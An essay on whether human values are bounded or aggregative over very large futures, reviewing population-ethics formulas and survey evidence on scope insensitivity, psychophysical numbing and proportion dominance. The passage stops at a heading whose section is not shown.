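# How people value very large futures and lost cosmic resources: the evidence and its moral weight

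## What would it mean for human values to be bounded?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. Philosophers in the field disagree about how much better a future becomes as its population grows. Suppose one future holds a billion happy lives and another holds a billion times as many, all equally happy. On some views the larger future is a billion times better, while on others it is only slightly better, because the smaller one is already about as good as a future can be. Philosophers have mostly tested principles against imagined cases. Psychologists and economists have surveyed the public, with questions such as how much people would pay to prevent larger harms and how bad they think human extinction would be.

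Values are *aggregative* if the good in separate lives or places adds up without limit, so that twice as much of it is twice as good. Values are *bounded* if no outcome, however large, can exceed some finite level of goodness. Further good can still count for something on a bounded view, because value may keep rising by smaller and smaller steps towards a limit it never reaches.

The dispute matters mainly because the future may be very large. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and sustains a billion people at a time. At a century per life, that makes at least 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million for every person now alive. This cautious estimate excludes space settlement. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, report that Bostrom's estimate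 rises to 10³² century-long lives if humanity settles the stars, or 10⁵² if computers can run simulated lives.

If the good in all those lives adds up, tiny improvements in the odds of survival are worth a great deal. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save, on average, a hundred million of the 10¹⁶ lives. If value instead levels off after a few flourishing centuries, nearly all of those lives add next to nothing, and the case against extinction depends mainly on people alive now and their nearer descendants.

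### Adding up lives, and measuring the total

Tarsney and Thomas state the aggregative idea precisely. A theory is additive if the value of a population is the sum, over all welfare levels w, of X(w) × f(w), where X(w) is the number of lives at level w and f(w) is the value each of those lives contributes. A life's contribution then depends only on its welfare, not on how many other lives there are. *Totalism*, which ranks populations by their total welfare, is the simplest case, with f(w) = w. *Averagism*, which ranks them by welfare per person, is not additive.

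Their example shows how much totalism and averagism can disagree. Ten billion people exist, each with a welfare of 1. One option is to raise everyone to 2. Another is to leave them as they are and create n new people with a welfare of 1.5. The second option is better under totalism once n exceeds about 6.7 billion, but it is never better under averagism. However many people are added, the average stays below 1.5, whereas the first option raises it to 2.

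Saying that one future is "twice as good" as another also requires a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, define one using gambles, with extinction set at zero. Future B is exactly twice as good as future A if a 50–50 gamble between B and extinction is as good as getting A for certain, and more than twice as good if the gamble is better.

Some philosophers doubt that goodness comes in exact amounts. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, held that five minutes of ecstasy could not be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement, even for a judge who knew every relevant fact. But he allowed precision where two things differ in a single measurable respect, as when one pain lasts twice as long as another of the same intensity. Futures that differ only in how many equally good lives they contain look much more like the two pains than like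 ecstasy and amusement, so assigning them exact amounts of goodness is at least a reasonable idealisation.

### Four shapes of value

Let R be the resources that humanity puts to good use, measured in solar systems. Suppose every solar system supports the same number of equally good lives, so R is proportional to the number of lives. Let V be the value of the resulting future. All four formulas below give extinction a value of zero.

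| Shape | Formula | Effect of doubling R, once R is large | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | V = R | Value doubles | None |
| Square root | V = √R | Value rises by about 41% | None |
| Logarithmic | V = log(1 + R) | Value rises by the same fixed amount each time | None |
| Saturating | V = R/(R + k) | The gap to the limit roughly halves | 1 |

The constant k in the last row is the quantity of resources at which value reaches half its limit. Other curves with an upper limit would also work. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, which also published Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, defines "bounded total utilitarianism" by the formula V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ). Each v is one person's wellbeing, and f is any function that always rises but has an upper bound. Wellbeing is therefore added up across people, but the value of the world does not grow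 in proportion to that total.

Value is *diminishing* when each further unit adds less than the one before. Three of the four curves diminish, but only the saturating one has a limit. Whether a diminishing value has a limit depends on how fast the gains shrink. Parfit illustrates a bounded value with the sum of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which never rises above one. The terms also shrink in the sum of a half, a third, a quarter, a fifth and so on, but that sum eventually passes any number. The eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli treated money in this second way. On his logarithmic scale, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, going from $2 to $4 adds as much utility as going from $512 to $1,024, and there is no maximum. Parfit's label "Diminishing Value Views" can therefore mislead, because it covers only views that also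 have an upper limit.

The difference between bounded value and merely diminishing marginal value can matter a great deal. Totalism implies the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit's name for the claim that, for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living. In the 1980s Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng tried to avoid this conclusion by multiplying average wellbeing by a function f(n) of the number of people, n. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021) recount in *Revisiting variable-value population principles* that Ng's version escapes the conclusion if and only if f is bounded, so it is not enough for each additional person to add less to f than the one before.

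The number of people with a wellbeing of 0.1 needed to outweigh a hundred people with a wellbeing of 10 depends on f. If f is the square root of n, a little over a million are enough. If f(n) = n/(n + 1), no number is enough, because the lives at 0.1 can never be worth more than 0.1 in total, and the hundred are worth 9.9. If f(n) = log(1 + n), it takes about 10²⁰⁰, so in theory enough people at 0.1 would still outweigh the hundred. But that number is far larger than the largest of Bostrom's estimates, so in this example a person with logarithmic values would make the same choice as a person whose values have a ceiling, for any population that could ever live.

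A refusal to trade does not prove a ceiling on value, either. Parfit preferred a different view, on which each additional life worth living adds as much value as the last, without limit, yet no number of much poorer lives could outweigh enough excellent ones. He conceded that neither positions on a scale nor real numbers can represent this view, so no curve in the table shows it. If a survey respondent says that no number of dull lives could make up for the loss of a flourishing civilisation, the answer fits Parfit's view as well as it fits bounded value.

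### Keeping 1% of the reachable universe

Suppose the reachable universe holds 10²² solar systems' worth of resources, and humanity keeps 1% of them, or 10²⁰, while the rest benefit no one. Let k = 1.

If value is *linear in resources*, losing 99% of the resources loses 99% of the value, so humanity keeps 10²⁰/10²², or 1%, of the value it could have had. With square-root values it keeps 10¹⁰/10¹¹, or 10%. With logarithmic values it keeps 20/22, or about 91%. With saturating values it loses around one part in 10²⁰, which is too small to matter. Under the gamble definition, someone with linear values should give up the secure 1% of resources for any chance above 1% of getting everything, with extinction as the alternative. Someone with logarithmic values should do so only if the chance is above about 91%.

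The numbers are illustrative. Forethought uses 10²² as a rough count of accessible star systems, while *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, 2005) estimates that signals from Earth can ever reach about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Using the lower count barely changes the logarithmic share. The choice of unit matters more. Moorhouse and MacAskill work with 20 billion reachable galaxies, and if R counts galaxies instead of solar systems, the logarithmic share falls from 91% to 81%. The linear and square-root shares do not depend on the unit.

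The saturating curve's implications depend almost entirely on k. If k = 1, a single solar system used well achieves half of all possible value, which suits the intuition that a happy society confined to our solar system would already be close to ideal. If k = 10²², humanity's 1% of the resources yields only about 2% of the achievable value, close to the 1% that a linear view gives. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a bounded view with a very high bound is linear in practice. We therefore learn little from knowing that someone's values are bounded unless we also know roughly where they level off.

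What the bound applies to also matters. Suppose it limits the value of the universe as a whole, and distant civilisations already use 10³⁰ solar systems well. Then even with k = 1, humanity's 10²⁰ adds only 1% of what the full 10²² would have added, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Tarsney and Thomas prove a similar result for averagism, whose rankings come to match those of an additive theory when a large enough population exists whatever anyone chooses. Spears and Stefánsson, in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, conclude that two leading theories of the type Hurka and Ng began are also nearly totalist, given plausible assumptions about the world's population across time and granting that adding good lives is an improvement in at least some very mild cases.

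A bound that makes a practical difference therefore has to limit the value that humanity itself adds. Questions about human extinction or population size are most naturally read as being about that contribution. Philosophers find such bounds awkward. In his dissertation proposal, *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead objects that if later generations count for less because earlier ones have already lived, then the value of averting a catastrophe depends on events in the distant past. Despite such problems, he ends by recommending a bounded utility function, because without one almost any evidence would oblige people to devote everything they have to even the smallest chance of an infinitely good outcome.

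The bounds discussed so far apply only to goodness. Parfit thought it indefensible to say that the badness of wretched lives diminishes as their number grows, and Forethought likewise finds a lower bound on value very implausible. Forethought points out that if goodness is capped at about what one solar system can hold while badness grows with resources, the worst use of 10²² star systems is more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a minuscule chance of that outcome would then make human survival bad in expectation. People can hold bounded views about happiness without having considered this implication.

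### Wants, moral judgments and survey answers

People may value resources along one curve when spending on themselves and along another when spending to make the world better. Economists can write this as U = f(x) + g(y), where x is what a person spends on herself and y is what she spends on things she considers morally good. Forethought discusses the hypothesis that f flattens quickly while g stays close to a straight line. Someone with these preferences would have no personal use for a second solar system but would still think it better for that system to be full of happy people than empty.

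Forethought also gives reasons not to rely on the hypothesis. Some selfish wants may be roughly linear, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. And g could itself saturate, which is the point at issue in the dispute over bounded values. Answers to the survey question "How much would you pay?" depend on both curves, since the money comes out of x, while "Which of these two worlds is better?" is meant to elicit moral judgment alone. The second kind of question matters especially for population size because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill observe, a larger society need not make anyone who already exists better off, so people might never miss it.

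A stated answer also differs from a *reflective judgment*, which is what a person holds after being prompted to think, compare cases or consider consequences. Respondents often give much the same answer when the amount at stake grows enormously. Their values may really level off, or they may not have grasped the size of the increase. Some defenders of totalism argue that people find the Repugnant Conclusion distasteful because they fail to grasp large numbers. Parfit granted that people misjudge large numbers in some domains, such as when they consider how much natural selection can achieve in millions of years. He denied that this explains the distaste, since a person who cannot picture a trillion lives can still understand the belief that no number of them would be enough.

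Moorhouse and MacAskill are warier of judgments about the far future, where neither experience nor theory does much to correct a bias. Both positions allow that reflection could move people in either direction. One respondent, shown two numbers side by side, may realise that she had ignored a factor of a million. Another may consider the same factor and still say that a thousand flourishing worlds are plenty. Only the second respondent has given good evidence that her values are bounded.

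## Do people pay more when more is at stake?

Clean air and living seabirds are not sold in markets, so economists often estimate their value through *contingent valuation*. They describe the good and ask people for their *willingness to pay*, the largest sum they would give up to get it. Critics of the method have long claimed that people name much the same sum whether the amount of the good is large or small. Economists call this *scope insensitivity*. The term covers answers that do not change at all and answers that change less than proportionally with the amount at stake. If people's values were proportional to the number of birds and their answers reflected those values, they would offer ten times as much for ten times as many birds.

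### Birds, lakes and wilderness

The best-known evidence comes from a survey about birds that die in open ponds of waste oil. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues gave each of 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta one of three questionnaires. These put the annual deaths at 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000, out of 8.5 million waterfowl on the migration route. All three described the same remedy, a federal rule that would make owners cover their ponds with wire netting and so raise the price of oil products. Respondents wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year in higher prices. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average by a tenth. The median was $25 in every group, according to Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and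 Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, which also reports the averages.

Exxon paid for the study. Its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the company expected government trustees to claim damages for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Contingent valuation was the way to estimate that harm in dollars, so Exxon stood to gain if the method looked unreliable. Kevin Boyle, a co-author, writes in a foreword to the 2010 edition that the team prepared the studies "in anticipation of litigation", and that Exxon influenced neither the topics nor the conduct of the work. William Desvousges, the lead author, describes a closer relationship in his preface. His team was answering a request for proposals that listed Exxon's research ideas, and he thanks company staff for "invaluable guidance and comments on all aspects of the research". He also says he expected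 the survey to pass such a simple test and was surprised by the result.

The method's defenders also had clients. The State of Alaska commissioned a contingent valuation study for its lawsuit against Exxon, and Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) later published it as *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*. Much of the early argument about scope was between people working on opposite sides of the same lawsuit, though nothing here suggests that either side made up its numbers.

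The idea is older than the oil spill. At a government workshop in 1984, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman showed a graph from a short telephone survey in Ontario. The survey asked what people would pay in tax to maintain the fishing in the lakes of one small region, Muskoka, in those of another, Haliburton, and in all the lakes of the province (Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues, 2001, *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*). The three curves looked much alike, and Kahneman concluded that people would pay almost as much for one region as for all of Ontario. Writing with Jack Knetsch in 1992, he described the sum for the whole province as "only slightly higher". Neither of Kahneman's publications on the survey contains a statistical test. When Carson read the amounts off the graph, he found that people offered about 50% more for all the lakes than for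 Muskoka's, which is a small premium for a whole province but more than a slight one.

The wilderness studies can also be read in different ways. Peter Diamond and colleagues, whose work Exxon also sponsored, asked separate groups what they would pay to keep commercial logging out of one of three wilderness areas in the Rocky Mountain states, which covered 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. They found no significant difference between the groups. But their test ignored the order of the sizes, and when Carson and a colleague fitted a straight line to the same data, the amounts rose with acreage. Another group said they would pay an average of $28.54 for the largest of the three areas, which holds about a tenth of the region's protected acreage, and a further group said they would pay an average of $78.90 for all 57 areas together.

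Eliezer Yudkowsky's popular essay *Scope Insensitivity* reports that residents would pay only 28% more for 57 wilderness areas than for one, citing another chapter of the same Exxon-sponsored volume, by Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard. But the averages Carson reports imply an increase of 176%. By both figures, payment rises far more slowly than the amount of wilderness.

### The reply from the economists

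Carson accepts that studies can produce scope insensitivity but denies that it is inevitable. He collected the studies published since Kahneman's talk in which separate groups valued different amounts or versions of a good, and listed more than 30 in which the groups' payments differed significantly in the expected direction. These studies covered topics including car deaths, hospital waiting times, old-growth forest, marine debris and the survival of sea turtles. Nineteen dealt with goods that many people value without ever using, such as remote wildlife. Only a handful of studies failed to find the expected difference, and Carson blames most of these failures on small samples, poor questionnaires, or quick interviews by telephone and in shopping malls, where respondents have little reason to concentrate.

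He applied the same scrutiny to a repeat of the bird study, in which David Schkade and John Payne had 87 people think aloud as they answered. The average payments were $84, $62 and $122, but the dip in the middle came from a few enormous answers. Without the two largest, the averages rose at each step, from $54 to $62 to $88. In the original bird study, payments did not rise at every step even after he trimmed the extreme answers, and he conceded that this study probably supports the critics.

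Carson's list has weaknesses too. He accepted any difference significant at the 10% level, and two entries are his reanalyses of data from which the original researchers had drawn the opposite conclusion. Many of the studies compare goods that differ in kind, such as two pollution programmes or two forms of angina, so they show that respondents notice what they are buying, but not how they respond to a change in quantity. Heberlein and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the method, get a less favourable count from the same review. Of the 22 studies they count as investigating scope, four failed outright and two gave mixed results. They suggest that physicists would not accept a law of gravity that failed one time in five.

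The test is also easier to pass than it sounds. Economic theory requires only that people pay more for more of something they want, and Carson says the test has no bearing on how much more. If one group offered $80 for 2,000 birds and another offered $95 for 200,000, the survey would pass, given large enough samples. That may be enough for an economist defending a survey in court, but it does not help much in deciding whether people's values are aggregative, which depends on the size of the increase.

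### How much more do people pay?

*Scope elasticity* is the percentage change in payment that goes with a 1% change in the amount of the good. An elasticity of 1 means that payment rises in proportion to the amount, and 0 means that it does not rise at all. If the elasticity is a constant e, multiplying the amount by ten multiplies the payment by 10 to the power e. An elasticity of 0.5 therefore gives the square-root curve, on which a hundredfold increase in the good yields a tenfold increase in payment.

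Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, calculated elasticities for a carefully prepared survey about oil spills. A polling company surveyed 1,400 members of a Norwegian web panel in April 2013. Respondents read that a shipping accident would pollute the Lofoten Islands within ten years unless the government took new precautions. Each read about one of four spills, which would pollute between 5 and 400 kilometres of coast and kill corresponding numbers of birds and seals. They then accepted or refused a yearly tax of 100 to 2,500 kroner to prevent it. The estimated average payments were 1,086 kroner for the small spill, 1,418 for the medium, 1,639 for the large and 1,869 for the very large, or roughly $116 to $200 at the exchange rate of early 2020.

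Payments rose at every step, but they were only 72% higher for eighty times as much ruined coastline. The table compares this result with the earlier studies. Its last column gives the constant elasticity that would produce the observed change in payments between the smallest and largest versions.

| Study | Good multiplied by | Average payment multiplied by | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
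| Birds, Desvousges and colleagues | 100 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| Birds, Schkade and Payne, all answers | 100 | 1.45 | 0.08 |
| Birds, Schkade and Payne, without the two largest answers | 100 | 1.64 | 0.11 |
| Oil spills, Lopes and Kipperberg | 80 | 1.72 | 0.12 |
| Wilderness, one area against all 57 | about 10 | 2.76 | 0.44 |

Lopes and Kipperberg themselves report a higher elasticity, 0.27, for the smallest spill against the largest, and an average of 0.18 across all six pairs of spills. They divide each change by the midpoint of the two values, so no increase can count as more than 200%. The eightyfold increase in damage counts as 195% and the rise in payment as 53%, which gives 0.27. The choice of formula matters because economists have begun to ask whether the response to scope is *adequate* as well as whether it exists. Lopes and Kipperberg consider 0.2 adequate, in line with estimates from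 Australian coasts and Swiss forests, while other researchers have proposed thresholds of 0.2 or 0.5. The response between the smallest and largest spills meets the 0.2 threshold on their formula but not on the one in the table. At an elasticity of 0.2, people would still pay only about 58% more for ten times as much, which is far from proportional.

The Norwegian result also depends on some choices in the analysis. Payments differ clearly only between the smallest and largest spills, and the average test across all six pairs is not statistically significant. Lopes and Kipperberg dropped the quarter of respondents who gave no valid reason for their answers, and the evidence for scope weakens when those people are included. An estimation method that assumes less about how payments are distributed gives 1,141 kroner for the smallest spill and 1,327 for the largest, a rise of only 16%. Of three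 earlier oil-spill surveys that showed different spills to different groups, only one, by Richard Bishop and colleagues in 2017, passed a scope test.

Most well-run surveys find that people pay more when more is at stake, but the increase isn't close to proportional in any of those with usable quantities.

### Why do payments rise so slowly?

The simplest explanation is that people care less about each further unit of the good. Lopes and Kipperberg favour this explanation for Lofoten. Norwegians regard the islands as exceptional, so once oil has spoiled them, the length of the slick may not matter much. The data fit a logarithmic curve well, with each doubling of the damaged coastline adding roughly 120 kroner to what people would pay. Lopes and Kipperberg also cite a survey on giant panda habitat, in which people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares and practically nothing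 per hectare by 200. But value can level off within one archipelago or for one species without levelling off for the world as a whole. Someone could think a second spill in Lofoten would add little harm and still think spills in a hundred separate archipelagos would be a hundred times as bad as a spill in one.

Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and Schkade proposed a psychological explanation in 1999. People who read about the oil ponds picture one exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and how strongly they feel determines how much they say they would pay. They picture the same bird whether the total is 2,000 or 200,000, so the number can add only a little. If this is right, we can learn almost nothing from the answers about how respondents would value the larger total if they grasped it.

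People may take in numbers more easily when they have something to compare them with. In the bird study each person saw a single figure, which psychologists call *separate evaluation*. In *joint evaluation* the same person sees several amounts, and Carson reports that payments then almost always rise with the amount. Kahneman thought such results uninformative, because respondents who see a larger number may raise their offer just to look consistent. Carson answers with a survey on the water level of Mono Lake in California, in which respondents were evidently thinking about the lake and not simply offering more for more water. They valued a first rise in the water highly and a second rise even more, but they valued a third much less, because it would have toppled many of the rock towers that make the lake famous.

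Kahneman and Knetsch had earlier suggested that people are buying moral satisfaction, often called a *warm glow*. A respondent who gives $25 to a good cause feels that she has done her part, and she would feel the same if the cause were ten times as large. Many economists replied that her motive doesn't matter as long as she would really pay. That is a fair answer in a dispute about damages, but a payment for a warm glow is poor evidence of how good the payer thinks the outcome is. Lopes and Kipperberg tested for this effect using the reasons respondents gave for their answers. When they adjusted for people who said, for instance, that their household would pay for any good environmental purpose, payments fell for every spill and the elasticity on their formula rose from 0.27 to 0.38. The statistical tests for scope did not improve, so the warm glow probably explains at most part of the pattern.

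Another possible explanation is that respondents who hear only that 2,000 birds are dying assume the species is rare, since otherwise nobody would commission a survey about so few. They would then value each bird more than respondents who hear about 200,000. This inference is not among the 13 explanations that Lopes and Kipperberg gathered from the environmental literature. It also fits the bird study poorly, because Desvousges and colleagues told every group how many waterfowl use the migration route and what share of them died. It could matter more in surveys with vaguer descriptions.

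The bird study fits better with the explanation that respondents guessed what the policy would cost. In pretests, Desvousges and colleagues noticed that people often tried to do this instead of deciding what the policy was worth to them. The final questionnaire discouraged it in a bold sentence. Any respondent who still estimated the cost had no reason to name a higher figure for more birds, since the netting was the same in all three versions.

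Disbelief is the explanation with the strongest direct evidence. Lopes and Kipperberg had told everyone that a spill was certain without new precautions, but when they asked afterwards how likely each spill was, respondents put the small one at 54% on average, the medium at 43%, the large at 33% and the very large at 27%. People offered protection from the very large spill were paying to prevent something they thought half as likely as the small one. With the probabilities equalised, estimated payments run from 1,020 to 2,394 kroner and the elasticity rises from 0.27 to 0.41. Disbelief may also explain why respondents in a survey on Kentucky horse farms offered less to preserve all of the farms than to preserve three-quarters of them. The researcher, Richard Ready, suspected that they found complete preservation implausible. In Norway, disbelief still leaves most of the gap unexplained, since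 the corrected payments rise by a factor of 2.3 while the damage rises by a factor of 80.

### Linear values and a limited income

People cannot offer more money than they have, even if they believe everything in the survey and value outcomes in exact proportion to their size. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of someone who would spend $100 to save ten swans. On a proportional view, she ought to spend $1,000,000 to save 100,000, but she does not have that much. Each further amount would also require a greater sacrifice, such as giving up a night out, then a holiday, then a year's rent.

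The split between personal and moral value, U = f(x) + g(y), shows how this works. Suppose a woman has an income of m dollars. Her personal value f is the logarithm of what she has left to spend, and her moral value g is exactly proportional to the number of birds saved, N. She will pay p for the birds up to the point where the personal loss equals the moral gain, which is where log m − log(m − p) = aN. The constant a measures how much she cares about one bird. Solving for p gives

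p = m × (1 − e^(−aN)).

This is a saturating curve. Payment levels off at m, although the value she places on the birds never levels off at all.

If her income is $50,000 and she would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, the formula gives about $794 for 20,000, $7,400 for 200,000 and $39,900 for 2 million. She would pay nearly everything she has for 20 million, so she could pay no more for 200 million. Her scope elasticity starts near 1 and falls towards zero, even though her moral values remain linear.

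The same figures show that total income cannot explain the bird study. Someone who valued the birds linearly and offered $80 for the smallest number would have offered thousands of dollars for the largest, but the average respondent offered $88. Kahneman and Knetsch similarly observed that typical answers are far too small for wealth to constrain them much. The budget objection therefore depends on a budget smaller than total income. In 1996, Alan Randall and John Hoehn pointed out that rent, loans and other commitments use up most of a household's income in the short run, so a new environmental programme competes for what is left. If the woman in the example has only $100 a year to spare for good causes and guards it in the same way, she pays $80 for 2,000 birds and about $100 for either of the larger numbers, which looks quite like the Atlanta results.

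Lopes and Kipperberg tested for a budget effect by separating the poorest quarter of households from the rest. Accounting for income changed how much households would pay but did not make the payments more sensitive to the size of the spill, as Randall and Hoehn had also found. This suggests that income is not the main explanation in Norway. It does not rule out that households, including well-off ones, may set aside a small fixed amount for good causes.

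Some people may be offering a fair share of the cost rather than pricing the whole outcome. The commenter who discussed the swans would give $50 towards saving 2 million of them, reasoning that there would be enough money if one person in ten did the same. Such a contribution depends on what the rescue costs and how many people share the bill, and hardly at all on the value of the swans once the rescue seems worthwhile.

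For either reason, payments are the weakest evidence of people's values when the stakes are largest. Once a household has no more spare money to offer, a person who thinks a billion birds are a thousand times as important as a million will name the same sum as a person who thinks they are no more important. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to ask a question that doesn't involve the respondent's own money. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggests giving people a fixed sum that must go to charity and asking how they would spend it.

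## Does each further life count for less?

Psychologists have run similar experiments with human lives instead of swans. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked students how a government or a charity should act, so that their own budgets did not limit their answers. The students valued saving the same number of people more when fewer people were at risk.

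In the first experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues told 54 students to imagine that they were officials of a small developing country. Two of the programmes they could fund would give clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera in Zaire. Each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme separately with a road programme and a jobs programme of about the same cost, on a scale where positive numbers favoured the refugees and 6 was the maximum. The programme for the small camp averaged 0.45 and the one for the large camp −0.20. When the researchers then asked directly where it was better to save lives, 44% of the students chose the smaller camp, 14% chose the larger and 42% had no preference.

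Few students raised the risks that could make the small camp a sensible choice. Handing out scarce water in a huge camp might start a riot, or leave the people it saves exposed to fresh infection. Only one student mentioned riots, and seven mentioned infection, some of them as a reason to help the larger camp.

Next, 162 students considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 disease victims alive each day. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59% of the time. These figures leave out the 17% of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp. Another 23% made the opposite mistake, which ought to have made them favour the large camps.

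### Numbing or percentages?

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues explain these results by analogy with the senses. The strength of a sensation often grows as a power of the physical stimulus, with an exponent below 1. If the exponent for brightness is 0.5, a light must be four times as intense to look twice as bright. They call the same diminishing sensitivity in how people value lives *psychophysical numbing*. Prospect theory, the account of decision-making that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also includes diminishing sensitivity. On that theory, cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 feels like a larger improvement than cutting it from 99,000 to 98,000.

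In an earlier study of how people perceive war deaths, a team that included Slovic estimated an exponent of 0.32. With that exponent, a war with nine times as many deaths seems only about twice as great. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues say three times, which would require an exponent of 0.5.) When the researchers presented the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, which means judgments were almost exactly proportional to the figures. Changing the units should not change how bad a war seems, so the lower exponent probably reflects trouble with large numbers more than a considered view about lives.

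A power curve has no ceiling, so with this kind of numbing each further life adds less value, but the total keeps growing without limit. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes something closer to a limit. As the number of victims grows, people's compassion, including the aid they give, quickly levels off and sometimes falls. A fall is hard to read as a judgment of value, since hardly anyone would argue that rescuing two people is worth less than rescuing one. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) sees "profound incoherence" in how a life loses its value when it is one of many in danger, though people protect it vigorously when it is the only one.

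A simpler explanation for the refugee results may be that the students looked at percentages. The plane met 45% of a small camp's need for clean water but only 2% of a large camp's. Those figures imply about 3,300 disease victims in a small camp and 75,000 in a large one. In one large camp, other countries already met 93% of the need, so the plane would cut the number of victims without water from about 5,250 to 3,750. In a small camp with little earlier aid, it would cut the number from about 3,170 to 1,670. If each death matters less as the toll rises, these two rescues should have roughly similar value, and both should have far more value than a rescue in a large camp where nearly everyone lacked water. The students did give somewhat higher ratings where earlier aid had met most of the need (5.73 against 5.27). But they rated large camps lower by about the same amount whether earlier aid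 had met most of the need or little of it, which fits a focus on percentages better than the idea that each further death matters less.

### Why judging by proportion differs from having a bound

*Proportion Dominance* (Bartels, 2006) tested whether people would choose the option that saved a larger share of those at risk even when it saved fewer lives. This sensitivity to the share saved is called *proportion dominance*. In one scenario, someone has released anthrax over two cities and there is only enough antibiotic for one programme. Programme A would save 225 of the 300 people at risk in the first city, and Programme B would save 230 of the 920 at risk in the second. Across this and similar dilemmas, some of which concerned natural resources, 48% of the responses from 44 students favoured the option that saved the larger share.

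Bounded values do not explain a preference for Programme A. Someone whose values are bounded in the total number of lives saved still prefers saving 230 people to saving 225, because a bounded curve never stops rising. Judging by proportion also involves no diminishing returns within a single emergency, since under that rule saving 200 people out of 1,000 is exactly twice as good as saving 100 of them. The verdict also depends on how one defines the group. The two cities together have 1,220 people at risk, of whom Programme A saves 18.4% and Programme B saves 18.9%, so judging by proportion across both cities favours Programme B.

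Diminishing sensitivity could lead someone to choose Programme A, but only if she applied it to each city separately. Suppose she measures how bad a city's deaths are by the square root of their number. Programme A leaves 75 dead in one city and 920 in the other, and √75 + √920 is about 39.0. Programme B leaves 300 and 690 dead, which comes to about 43.6. Programme A therefore looks less bad, although five more people die under it. If she took the square root of the total instead, she would choose Programme B, because it leaves 990 dead rather than 995.

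A respondent who says that saving 1,500 people is worth less in a larger crisis may be judging by the proportion of those at risk who are saved. Or she may respond to each crisis separately, with each further death in it affecting her less. Neither way of judging commits her to the view that there is a limit to how much good the world can contain.

### Seeing the options side by side

People rely on percentages partly because a single number is hard to judge alone. In a study by the psychologist Christopher Hsee, people who saw one serving of ice cream offered more for seven ounces in an overfilled cup than others offered for eight ounces in an underfilled one. People who saw both offered more for the eight ounces. Michael Birnbaum made a similar point in a 1999 paper, "How to show that 9 > 221", by collecting judgments of the two numbers from separate groups.

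Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' third experiment shows how much this matters for lives. They asked 165 students to act as chair of a charitable foundation with $10 million to give to medical research. The students read about three diseases one at a time and said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve the money. About 65% set a higher minimum for diseases that killed more people. The table gives this group's median answers. All the students then saw the three treatments side by side, with what each would achieve, and ranked them.

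| Yearly deaths from the disease | Lives a treatment must save to deserve funding | Share of deaths | Lives saved in the ranking task | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 9,000 | 60% | 10,000 | 67% |
| 160,000 | 60,000 | 38% | 15,000 | 9% |
| 290,000 | 100,000 | 34% | 20,000 | 7% |

In the ranking task, about 60% of the students put the treatments in order of lives saved and only 16% in order of the proportion saved. (The published shares for the three groups add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong.)

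The answers to the first task are strange if we read them as prices, because a foundation that requires 100,000 lives to be saved for $10 million values each life at no more than $100. Another 28% of the students gave the same number for every disease, and their median was 100 lives, a thousandth of the others' median for the deadliest disease. The question gave no guide to what $10 million normally achieves, so many students probably took a disease's death toll as a clue to what a worthwhile treatment would do. The rankings are better evidence of what the students valued, because the students could see the relevant numbers when ranking.

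Bartels's students still showed proportion dominance in joint evaluation, even though they could see that 230 is more than 225. The small difference of five lives may have made the difference between 75% and 25% hard to ignore. In a follow-up with 70 students, Bartels displayed the numbers again after the choices and asked how much weight each consideration *should* have. Forty-nine rated the number saved as more important than the proportion. Students who had leaned towards the larger share tended to say that the number should have influenced them more than it did. Bartels did not let them choose again, so the experiment shows that most of the students endorsed counting lives on reflection, but not how many would have changed their choices.

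People who like to think things through also rely less on proportions. Bartels selected 54 students with strongly analytical or strongly intuitive habits of thought. On a scale from 0 (always favouring the number saved) to 1 (always favouring the proportion saved), the analytical group averaged 0.34 and the intuitive group 0.52. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* reports, based on response times and tests of numeracy and reflection, that people who would rather save ten out of ten than 11 out of 100 deliberated less. This pattern appeared only where favouring the proportion meant saving fewer people. These results suggest that most people move towards adding up lives when they reflect on small rescues.

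### Asking about one person first

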